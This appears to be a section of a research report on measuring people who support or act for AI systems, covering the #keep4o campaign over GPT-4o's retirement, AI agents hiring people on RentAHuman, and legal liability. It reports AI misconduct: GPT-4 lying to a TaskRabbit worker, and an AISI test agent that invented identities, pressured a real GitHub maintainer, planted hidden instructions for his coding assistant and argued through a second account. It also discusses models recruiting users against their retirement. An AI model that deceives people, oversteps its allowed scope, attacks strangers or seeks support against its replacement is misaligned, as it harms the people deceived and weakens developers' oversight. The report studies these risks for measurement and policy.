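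OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to worrying conversations and reviewed its definitions with outside experts. The guide distinguishes healthy engagement from patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI then estimated how often signs of these patterns occurred in real use. This definition suits a company looking for users who may be coming to harm, but it is less suitable for measuring a power base, because a user whose relationships and work are going well might still campaign to save a favourite model.

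Detection errors can greatly distort an estimate of such a rare condition. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough genuine cases. By the formula used to correct the SysAdmin results, if the detector caught every genuine case but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, the true rate would be about 0.05%, or 400,000 people. If it flagged nobody wrongly but missed half the genuine cases, the true rate would be 0.3%, or 2.4 million. OpenAI's post gives neither error rate, so 1.2 million is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

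The two percentages also give a rough idea of how persistent the signs of attachment are. If the average user sends 50 messages a week, 0.03% of messages means ten flagged messages a week for each flagged user. That looks more like a habit than a single sentimental remark, provided OpenAI applied the same criteria to users and messages.

ChatGPT has since grown to a reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. At the same rate, 1.8 million of them would show signs of attachment, but there is little reason to assume the rate has held. OpenAI has replaced its default model several times and trained the newer ones to discourage emotional reliance, and people who joined in the past year may use ChatGPT differently from earlier users. OpenAI also warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved, so a new figure might not be comparable with the old one.

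*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025 and found signs of severe vulnerability in the user in about one in 300. It estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have around 300,000 such conversations daily, and about 76,000 with the potential to severely distort the user's view of reality. Vulnerable users are not necessarily attached to the model, since someone in crisis may ask for help once and never return. The daily estimates also count conversations rather than users, so one person could be counted ten times in a day.

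The study is more useful for deciding where to look. Software development accounted for around 40% of the conversations but carried very little risk of disempowerment, and the high-risk subjects made up a smaller share of use. A company could therefore double its traffic by selling to programmers and barely change the number of people at risk. To measure the second level, reliance, an analyst would need to follow the same users over time and find out which decisions they would have made without the model, which transcripts alone rarely show.

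### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Researchers can't usually remove a popular model to see who objects, but OpenAI removed GPT-4o twice, creating a kind of natural experiment. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. Users protested, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon reversed the removal. Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* says the reversal came less than 24 hours after the removal, while *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) dates it to some days after GPT-5's launch.

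OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would watch how many people used the model when deciding how long to keep it. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This time the retirement went ahead, after the protest had helped keep the model in ChatGPT for another 190 days.

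The main petition to keep the model began in April 2025, before either removal. It had just over 13,000 signatures on 2 February 2026 (PiunikaWeb, 2026) and 21,900 shortly after the retirement (Government Technology). Change.org later listed 23,689. The petition took about ten months to reach 13,000 signatures, then gained almost 9,000 more in a few weeks. An analyst who measured support in January would have missed much of it, because many people act only when they are about to lose something.

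The 21,900 signatures are few relative to ChatGPT's total users, but may be substantial relative to the number still using GPT-4o. There was one signature for every 37,000 weekly users in October 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that the 0.1% of daily users still using GPT-4o was about 100,000 people, or four or five for every signature. That estimate assumes 100 million daily users, which seems low for a service with over 800 million weekly users. If there were 400 million daily users, there would be one signature for every 18 daily GPT-4o users. Some signatories may also have stopped using the model or never used it.

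The 0.1% partly reflects OpenAI's decisions. It is a share of all users, although free users no longer had access to GPT-4o. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever model the user had chosen. Some people presumably stopped selecting GPT-4o when they could no longer count on getting it. A developer can lower a model's usage in these ways, deliberately or not, and then cite the low usage as a reason to retire it. The count of remaining users should therefore come with a record of who had access and on what terms.

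OpenAI also changed its newer models in response to the protest. It had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers said they needed time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. According to OpenAI, their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more help with creative ideas, a choice of styles such as "Friendly", and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, while business customers kept GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April. For the subscribers who preferred GPT-4o, at least, the persona outlasted the model to some extent, because OpenAI tried to reproduce what they liked in models with different weights.

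The two withdrawals happened under different conditions. In August users had no notice, the replacement was new, and the launch had other problems. In a message that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Altman admitted that the launch had been "a little more bumpy than we hoped for" and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Some of the anger may have been about this confusion. In February users had two weeks' notice, and OpenAI had spent six months with the chance to improve the alternatives. We therefore can't tell whether the second protest failed because fewer people cared or because the company was better prepared.

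### What the campaign wanted

The largest study of the #keep4o campaign is *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). It collected 61,846 original posts that used the hashtag on X from 1 August 2025 to 31 March 2026. The posts were in 38 languages and came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the 57,419 intelligible posts by theme, the reasons they gave for keeping GPT-4o, and what they demanded.

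About 40% of those posts gave a clear reason. Of the posts that did, 37% cited trust and the continuity of a relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its responses, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could give two reasons, and relational reasons often appeared with others. Of the posts that mentioned personal support or a history of working together, 63% also mentioned trust or the relationship.

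The demands were less focused on the model. Only 11,613 #keep4o posts, a fifth of the total, asked OpenAI to restore or maintain access to GPT-4o, while 12,748 asked the company to explain itself, respond to users or take responsibility for its decisions. An analyst who counted every account using the hashtag as a defender of GPT-4o would therefore include people whose main complaint was with OpenAI. Only 2% of posts discussed alternatives. Wu takes this as a sign that users questioned whether any replacement was viable, but people who had happily switched to another model would also have had little reason to keep posting under the hashtag.

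These percentages are provisional. Wu has checked the coding of reasons, using 200 posts, five language models and one human researcher. The five models agreed fairly well on the six main categories, with Fleiss' kappa between 0.64 and 0.76 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody has yet tested the coding of themes and demands in the same way.

A smaller study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), examined 1,482 posts and found relational attachment in 27% of them and dependence on the model for work or other tasks in 13%. One user called the loss of GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". Almost half of the posts that showed practical dependence also showed attachment, so the second and third levels are difficult to separate in practice, though they differ in principle.

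*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared Japanese and English comments on the first removal, includes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" and an English-speaking one who wanted the old model back because the new one reasoned badly and contradicted itself. Both would resist the retirement, but a more accurate successor might satisfy only the second. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. It tested the common claim that GPT-4o's successors were colder and concluded that the change was not in empathy. Even if that is right, a person who wrongly believes that a model was uniquely kind may defend it just as hard.

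The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026), created on 1 February, asked OpenAI to open-source the model. This would have directly affected the model's independence, because OpenAI could never have taken back the weights after releasing them. Few people were asking for this, however. Only 976 of the posts in Wu's study called for long-term preservation or independent use, and that category includes milder requests such as keeping old versions available.

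Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users set up their own versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, using the original model to train them. These versions still depend on OpenAI, which removed the API's "latest" version of GPT-4o on 17 February but kept an older one. An open-weight model trained to imitate GPT-4o would not depend on the company, but it would copy the persona and not the weights. Users who carry out tasks for such a persona belong among the people who act for an AI, not just those attached to one.

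### Whether the model sought support

There is no direct evidence that GPT-4o asked people to defend it. The publicly known facts fit a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI trained a model to be pleasant and some people became very fond of it. The company had rolled back an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, was not surprised that people become attached to chatbots, since they also form strong feelings for cars and houses. Those objects cannot seek affection, so users' attachment to a model does not by itself show that the model sought it.

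But the model's behaviour probably did contribute. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* quotes a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users to actively oppose its retirement. The model could have this effect without any information about its planned retirement. Dahl's formula can express the effect as the probability that a user protests after months with a warm model, minus the probability after months with a neutral one. A large difference would show that the model's style affects whether people defend it, but not whether the model aimed to be defended.

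OpenAI retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day. Comparing protests per regular user across the four models would give a very rough estimate of how much users' attachment to them differed. The estimate would be rough because people chose the models for different purposes.

Investigators could look for deliberate recruitment more directly. OpenAI could search a sample of GPT-4o conversations for cases in which the model brought up its own retirement, discouraged a user from switching, or suggested signing a petition. The search would have to distinguish these from replies to a user who had raised the subject. At the launch of GPT-5, for instance, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, and a sad one would have been weak evidence that the model wished to survive. Researchers could remove this ambiguity in a laboratory test by telling a model that it will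 soon be replaced, then having it talk with simulated users who don't know about the plan, some of them lonely. If the model told only the lonely users and asked them for help, that would be much more worrying than users signing a petition without the model's encouragement, however many signed.

A model that tried to recruit people might be good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. This was true even when the humans chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than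 three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate their own money to Save the Children.

These results concern an AI's capacity to persuade people in conversations that researchers set up, toward a goal the researchers chose. Someone persuaded to donate to Save the Children has not become a supporter of the AI. The AI's advantage also seems to have come from supplying large amounts of information quickly, since coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The people who loved GPT-4o mostly talked about warmth and trust, which may work quite differently. A chatbot could be excellent at winning arguments about taxes without any user becoming attached to it.

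Even weak persuasion could matter when a model has many users. If a model asked 800 million people to sign a petition and one in 10,000 agreed, it would gain 80,000 signatures, more than three times as many as the main petition for GPT-4o. But asking that many people would leave hundreds of millions of transcripts, so the appeal would be easy to discover. An appeal to only the most attached users would be harder to notice, and a larger share of them would probably agree.

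### Comparison with mass movements

The "3.5% rule" of Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth holds that nonviolent movements against governments have nearly always succeeded when at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at their peak. For ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025, that threshold would be 28 million people. OpenAI's estimate of the number of emotionally attached users is less than a twentieth of that figure, and the number of signatures on the main petition for GPT-4o was less than a thousandth of it.

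The comparison mainly helps prevent exaggeration, because campaigners' counts can look large in isolation. For example, Wu's posts had 58 million views, but viewing a post takes no effort and one person can account for many views. Signing a petition is also a much smaller commitment than joining a demonstration where police may be present.

*Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes the rule as a tendency, not a law. A movement in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 appears to have failed decisively despite participation of over 6%, and most successful mass movements never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth also thinks other factors, such as whether a movement can sustain itself, are probably as important as its size. The #keep4o campaign sustained itself fairly well. Wu found at least one post on 241 of the 243 days studied, although activity declined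 after the model's retirement.

The 3.5% rule transfers poorly to companies. In August 2025 a comparatively small group of users persuaded OpenAI to restore a model because doing so cost the company little and upset almost nobody, whereas a government that gives in to a mass movement may lose power. It is also unclear which population the 3.5% should be measured against. If it were the 100,000 people thought to be using GPT-4o each day, the threshold would be only 3,500, which the petition easily passed. An analyst would do better to ask what the developer would lose by refusing. Ten thousand cancelled subscriptions may matter more to it than a million signatures, and a few objections from engineers who run the servers could matter more than either.

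Chenoweth's work suggests a reason to measure attachment before a crisis. In a passage reproduced by the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, Chenoweth writes that large-scale participation usually reflects much wider support among people who stay at home. Measuring that wider support requires opinion polling. For an AI model, researchers could ask a random sample of users what they would do if it disappeared next month, then compare their answers with what they did when it was retired.

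### What regulators and companies track

The European Union tracks the first level through its Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online search engines to publish their average number of monthly EU users at least every six months (Pinsent Masons). Those with 45 million or more can face stricter duties, including assessing the risks they pose to society. ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to come under these rules on 31 August 2026 (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*).

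OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives an average of about 185.6 million monthly users for the six months to 30 September 2026. The figure covers only ChatGPT's online search features, and OpenAI cautions against using it for any other purpose. It would leave out someone who confides in ChatGPT every night without searching the web, but could include someone who looked up a train time once. It also combines all the models that answer searches.

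China's rules come closer to measuring attachment. The Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in sustained emotional interactions (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). Providers must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and prominently warn those who show signs of overdependence, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

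A provider that has to warn overdependent users needs some way to detect them, so it could also report how many it warned. It could easily lower that number by defining overdependence more narrowly, so regulators would need to know the criteria and test them on the same set of conversations at every company. Whether someone has used a chatbot for two hours is simpler to verify, but it is weaker evidence of attachment, because a student may spend an afternoon practising English with a chatbot without becoming attached to it.

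Providers must also assess the safety of their services and report to provincial regulators before launch and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The draft rules required these assessments to cover the number of users, their ages and how long they used the service, according to another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026). Time spent by age group would be a better starting point for measuring attachment than a user count alone. But launches and user thresholds do not occur on a regular schedule, and neither do the other triggers that Just Security lists, such as new features and major technical changes. Irregular reports would make it difficult to see whether dependence was growing.

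Companies' own tests mostly measure how models respond to attached users, not how many of them there are. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. The desired behaviour includes encouraging users to connect with other people. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations, OpenAI's automated graders judged that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians also found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o in conversations that indicated emotional reliance. The clinicians' rate of agreement on what counted as a good answer ranged from 71% to 77% across the mental health topics.

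A better score on these tests should mean fewer newly attached users in the long run, but it may anger users who are already attached. OpenAI said the original GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, and many GPT-4o users hated it for being cold. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they partly blamed the newer models' extra guardrails, which discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. A developer may therefore face less resistance if it makes a model more reserved early, before millions of people are attached.

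None of these arrangements includes a count of a model's defenders. Developers could provide much of the missing data whenever they retire a model by publishing how many people had access to it, how many had used it in the past week and month, how many complained or cancelled, and whether the company changed its plans as a result. They already have most of this information. Publishing it for every retirement, including those nobody protested, would also show whether GPT-4o was an exception.

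## Measuring the people who act for an AI

An intermediary is a person who acts in the world for an AI. A stranger who runs a $25 errand for a model is an intermediary, even if they have never heard of the model, but someone who has been devoted to a chatbot for years isn't one unless they do something on its behalf. OpenAI reported an early example in 2023. In a safety test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker asked if it was a robot.

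### Paid, persuaded, deceived or threatened

Each way of getting people to act for an AI leaves different records and stops working for different reasons:

| Why the person acts | Usual trace | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Task listings, transfers, proof of completed work | The money runs out or somebody freezes it |
| Persuasion | Posts, petitions, perhaps a company filing | The person changes their mind |
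| Deception | Messages, false accounts, the act itself | The person learns the truth |
| Threats | Often nothing | The threat loses its force |

The last column matters for the survival test. If a firm cancels its agent's card, the people the agent was paying will stop work, unless the agent has sole custody of other funds. Someone who acts out of conviction may continue after the firm switches the agent off. Persuaded supporters are therefore more likely than paid workers to be an independent holding, although paid workers are easier to find. Victims of threats have reason to keep quiet, so a lack of recorded cases would be weak evidence that there were none.

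An analyst should also record whether the person knows that an AI is directing them. A courier may assume that a small business booked the delivery, and a blackmail victim may assume that the blackmailer is human. Surveys can find only the people who know, so analysts have to find the rest through the records of platforms and AI companies.

The types overlap. A requester might pay a worker $15 each to open fifteen email accounts, claiming they are for software testing when they are for fraud. That worker is both paid and deceived. The analyst should record both, and ask whether the worker would have refused if unpaid or if told the real purpose.

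Acting for an AI is also easily confused with acting on its encouragement. An intermediary does something that the AI chose or specified. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told his Replika companion chatbot that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called the idea "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. Police later arrested him at a royal residence with a crossbow. According to Krook, the judge found that the encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. By Dahl's measure, then, the chatbot may have had some power over Chail. But the plan was his own, so he was not acting as the chatbot's intermediary.

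### What the RentAHuman listings show

The best data on paid intermediaries come from RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for tasks that software cannot do. Programmers Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. People list their skills and hourly rates and receive payment in cryptocurrency.

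Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 listings publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February. The site gives each poster an identifier that shows how they submitted the listing. The ordinary website accounted for 204 listings, and the other 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which let other software post directly. Those 99 came from only 28 identifiers, and the five busiest accounted for 49 of those listings.

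One of these accounts posted 20 listings under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", with a median gap of 28 seconds. That is too fast for someone filling in forms by hand, so software almost certainly posted them. However, a person could have written all 20 descriptions and run a script. Mehta and Deshkumar accept that a programmatic listing need not come from an autonomous AI. They also point out that listings posted by an agent using a web browser would look like a person's. The 32.7% is therefore a lower bound on automated posting, but it could be far higher than the share of tasks that an AI thought of itself.

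Applicants had almost no way to tell programmatic listings from the others. The requester-type field was "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 programmatic ones, and "other" or "founder" in the remaining three.

The median pay was $25 per worker, and 37.5% of listings offered less than $10. One programmatic account asked for photographs of a glacier with the GPS data intact. Another asked for people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to an address where the requester's software could collect it. Mehta and Deshkumar also found requests for help with fraud, such as opening email accounts in bulk or impersonating a software engineer in job interviews. People had posted some of these through the website, so crime on the platform is not evidence of criminal AI.

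Two programmatic listings show how hard it is to infer a motive from an advertisement. One offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body". This looks like an AI acquiring something for itself, but the agent's owner may have wanted a robot or been joking. The other was a request for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar present it as an agent sending a person to a physical location with no apparent human review. Krook quotes more of the text, which begins "My human David needs someone to meet him", so the agent's user was going to receive the drink and may well have asked for it.

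A second study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), collected 981 listings three months later, on 31 May. All but one came from RentAHuman. The study excluded advertisements and other posts that did not ask anyone to do anything, which left 779 listings. The platforms' data labelled the requester as an agent or bot in 72 of these, as human in 676 and as "other" in 31. The 72 agent or bot listings appeared under only 20 displayed names.

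| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Listings studied | 303 | 779 |
| Sign of an agent | Posted through a programmatic channel | Requester labelled agent or bot |
| Listings with that sign | 99 (32.7%) | 72 (9.2%) |
| Sources of those listings | 28 identifiers | 20 displayed names |

The February figure describes how listings reached the site, while the May figure depends on labels that users or platforms supplied, so the two don't show that agents' share of the listings fell by more than two thirds. If Mehta and Deshkumar had relied on the requester field, they would have found no agents at all, and the share would seem to have risen from zero to 9.2%. The drop in the programmatic share within February, to 24.3% after the launch week, is better evidence of a decline. Early experimenters may simply have lost interest.

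With so few sources, one frequent poster can change the results. Half of the 72 listings in May appeared under a single name. Requests for repeated work or checks appeared in 38.9% of all agent-labelled listings and 17.3% of human-labelled ones. Without the listings under that name, the figures were 8.3% and 16.6%, so the difference reversed. Agent-labelled listings also asked for physical action more often (75.0% compared with 44.7%), but YeckehZaare does not regard any difference in a single requirement as confirmed. Names are also an unreliable way to count requesters, since a requester can use several names or share one with others.

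The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends repeating the February study on other platforms and at other times before generalising from it. Other platforms may be difficult to study for now because they have very few listings. YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. When YeckehZaare checked again in August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

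### From registered workers to directed tasks

News coverage of RentAHuman tends to quote the number of people who have signed up. The platform reported 539,000 within two weeks of its launch and later more than 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). These figures are a very poor measure of the size of an AI workforce, because registering shows at most that someone might accept a job, and the job could come from a human. The lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary signed up mostly out of curiosity.

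The number of vacancies is also misleading. On the day of the February study, RentAHuman's home page advertised 12,049 "total bounties", its word for tasks. The 303 listings had exactly 12,049 places for workers, because one listing can ask for hundreds of people to do the same task. So the home page was probably counting places, which made the market look 40 times as large. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports more than 11,000 job ads on the site, which may also be a count of places.

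Few of the places led to work. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the 303 listings, or 97.4%, were at least partly filled, but this contradicts their data, in which 168 listings were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The 295 seems to be the number of places filled, not listings. If so, requesters had filled 2.4% of the 12,049 places, or about one for every 1,800 registered workers. Another table in the paper gives an overall fill rate of 0.8%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

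The same table gives even lower rates for the programmatic channels, 0.4% and 0.3%. If these are correct, software had filled at most about 48 places. Even that number assumes that all 12,049 places were in programmatic listings, which is impossible. An AI acting on its own initiative might not have filled any of them.

The number of filled places can also understate how much work people do. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no filled places. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester gained a follower but never accepted the application or paid, so a count of payments would have missed this work too.

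A better unit is the directed task, something an AI chose or specified and a person then did. To count one, an analyst needs evidence that the person completed the work and that the instruction came from the AI rather than from someone relaying it through the AI. Evidence of completion is fairly common because requesters often want proof. In the May audit, they asked for a photo in 37.1% of listings and a video in 26.6%. Establishing where the instruction came from usually requires the agent's transcript, which shows whether its user asked for the drink in Barcelona or the agent thought of it.

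The count should also show how many people did the tasks and how often they came back. One person who rents servers for an agent every week for a year performs 52 directed tasks, but is far more useful to it than 500 people who each perform one task by following an Instagram page for $1. It would help to report separately the tasks in which people lend their legal identity, their access to a system or their physical presence, since an AI most obviously lacks these. In YeckehZaare's coding, which offers a starting point, 48.5% of listings required physical action, 30.9% some proof of identity and 24.4% the use of an account.

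Most directed tasks will be harmless. Semafor mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. This was sensible, and the organisers could presumably have cancelled the delivery. The relevant measure of an independent power base is the number of tasks that people would still do for the agent after its principal had told them to stop.

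### The maintainer who refused

An AI can also try to get help from people who never offered it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge that involved finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. A maintainer, who looks after the project and is often unpaid, must approve changes to it. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

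The agent had chosen its target by mistake. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the developer's email address used a domain that the agent had also seen inside the test network, so the agent concluded that infecting his projects would give it control of a machine it needed for the challenge. It also sent him deceptive emails and hid instructions for his AI coding assistant in a comment on another of his projects. If the assistant had followed them, it would have acted for the agent with the developer's permissions, without him needing to do anything.

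Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer. The agent edited its code to look harmless and argued with him, then used a second account it had created to support the first. Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI, and for a while the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious.

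On a strict count, nobody acted for the agent in this incident. If the maintainer had given in, he would have been a deceived intermediary, unaware that an AI was involved. An indicator should record attempts and refusals as well as successes, because one that recorded only successes would have missed this incident. Counts of an AI's supporters based on public posts can also be too high, because the AI may be posing as a supporter, as it did here with the second account.

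AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same number of runs for Mythos 5. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and they include actions like leaving messages for other agents, so 19 is not the number of attempts to recruit people.

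These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI thinks the agent was trying to complete its task. If so, the maintainer would have been an obstacle that no longer interested the agent once it got past, much like the phone number that Mythos 5 tried to find money for in Anthropic's own tests.

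The agent may have thought that the maintainer was part of the simulation, and AISI's first report called the evidence mixed. Kumari summarises two follow-up reports from October in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI found that Mythos 5 kept attempting such attacks even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. It often acknowledged that it could cause harm, but frequently still reasoned as if the targets were simulated. When Anthropic restarted the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Each replay began with everything that the original agent had already done, so the 83% is not the chance that a fresh run would lead to an attack. The comparison is good evidence that models differ in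 how readily they attack strangers in the same situation.

### People who spread messages for a persona

Some people help an AI without being paid or obviously tricked. The essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes users who became deeply involved with a chatbot persona and spread its messages online. Some posted manifestos the chatbot had written, or prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's conversations. These users go further than those who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, because they publish the persona's output as well as defend it.

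The posts are easy to collect, but they don't show whose idea it was to publish. One user may have asked for a manifesto and posted it out of pride, while another posted one because the chatbot urged them to. Only the second was carrying out a directed task. With users' consent, researchers could read the conversations before the posts and record who first suggested publishing. They would also need to check that a person was behind each account, given what happened on GitHub. Lopez's examples come from people who chose to post in public, so they can't be used to estimate what share of users do this.

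The rate of spread may be more informative than the number of followers at any one time. If each person who posts a persona's prompts leads on average R others to do the same, and R is below 1, then N initial posters eventually lead to this total:

Total = N / (1 − R)

If each poster leads an average of R others to start posting, 1,000 initial posters grow to a total of 2,000 when R is 0.5 and 10,000 when R is 0.9. If R reaches 1, the spread continues until it runs out of susceptible people or somebody stops it. Researchers could estimate R by tracing distinctive phrases from one account to the next, though two people may get the same phrase independently from the same model. Changing the model could lower R abruptly, because the prompts might no longer produce the persona. The change would also partly test whether the arrangement can survive without that model. If the followers kept posting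 old messages or moved to an open-weight model, the developer alone could no longer end the arrangement.

### AI managers

An AI that manages a business may direct the same people every day. RentAHuman's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists "an AI-managed laundromat" among its experiments, which are meant to show how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. This is the company's own description, and it does not include how many people the AI hired or how often a person overruled it.

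Staff leave more records, such as contracts, payroll and tax filings, than one-off workers do, but these records would name the business as the employer whether or not an AI made the decisions. JURIST recalls that the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned forty years ago that a company could lose all its humans without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. An AI-managed laundromat still has people in it, but its filings wouldn't show who was in charge either.

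A more useful record would list the decisions to hire, dismiss, schedule and pay staff, and show how many took effect without a person's approval. It would not show whether employees are loyal to the AI or to the owner. Suppose an AI manager tells the staff to open on Sunday and the owner tells them to stay closed. If they stay closed, the AI has been exercising the owner's authority, and loses it as soon as the owner objects. If they open because the AI controls their wages, or because they have come to trust it more than the owner, the AI has supporters whom the owner cannot easily win back. An owner could learn something about employees' loyalty from ordinary disagreements, without staging a drill.

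### Who answers for the hired person's act

The law can usually punish someone who hires another person to commit a crime. Under English law, as Krook explains, someone who intentionally encourages or assists a crime can be guilty as if they had committed it themselves. Very little encouragement is needed. In a 1997 case, the Court of Appeal thought it would be enough for a man to reply "oh goody" on hearing that someone intends to kill his wife.

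A hired person who does not know that an act is criminal may be an "innocent agent", in which case the law generally treats the act as the crime of whoever used them. For example, if a thief sends a stolen painting with a courier who does not know it is stolen, only the thief is guilty.

This does not work when the sender is an AI. Suppose a user asks an agent to recover an unpaid debt by lawful means. The agent hires a worker to photograph the contents of the debtor's house and says that the house belongs to the client. The worker believes this and goes in. The agent is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind. The user asked only for lawful action, and the developer could not have foreseen this deception. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term that the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm by machines that nobody fully controls. The gap widens if the user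 is anonymous, or if one agent plans the job while others recruit the workers, so that no single instruction looks criminal.

Krook proposes to close it mainly by making people liable. Users and hired workers would face strict liability, which does not require proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. Users who deliberately got around an AI's safeguards would commit an offence based on intent. Developers would be responsible for public harm and systemic risks. Krook also considers holding the AI itself responsible, but finds this impractical.

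Strict liability seems more reasonable for users than for workers. The user chose the agent, gave it a payment card and can read its messages, whereas a worker asked to phone a library for its opening hours sees only that request. The phrase "common knowledge risks" may exempt that worker but not one who opens a hundred accounts for a stranger, though courts would have to decide the cases in between.

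Liability also affects measurement because it changes which records people keep. A user who is liable for an agent's hiring has good reason to log every task and require approval for unusual ones, but a worker who fears prosecution has good reason to delete their messages. Letting workers report suspicious jobs without incriminating themselves would probably produce better data than harsher penalties would.

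### Platforms that could report directed tasks

RentAHuman is in the best position to report paid tasks. It knows which channel each listing came through, how many people applied and how many places the requester filled, and it holds the payment until the work is done. It could publish the number of tasks completed each month by channel and the number of distinct accounts behind them. Mehta and Deshkumar also want it to label requesters accurately and to show workers which channel a listing came through.

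General freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork have many more workers, but agents would be harder to spot there. Krook points out that an agent can hire people on these sites with its user's login and credit card, so it would look like an ordinary customer. The company that runs the model may have a record of the agent writing the advertisement and choosing the worker, but not of whether the worker did the job. A reliable count would need records from both the company and the site.

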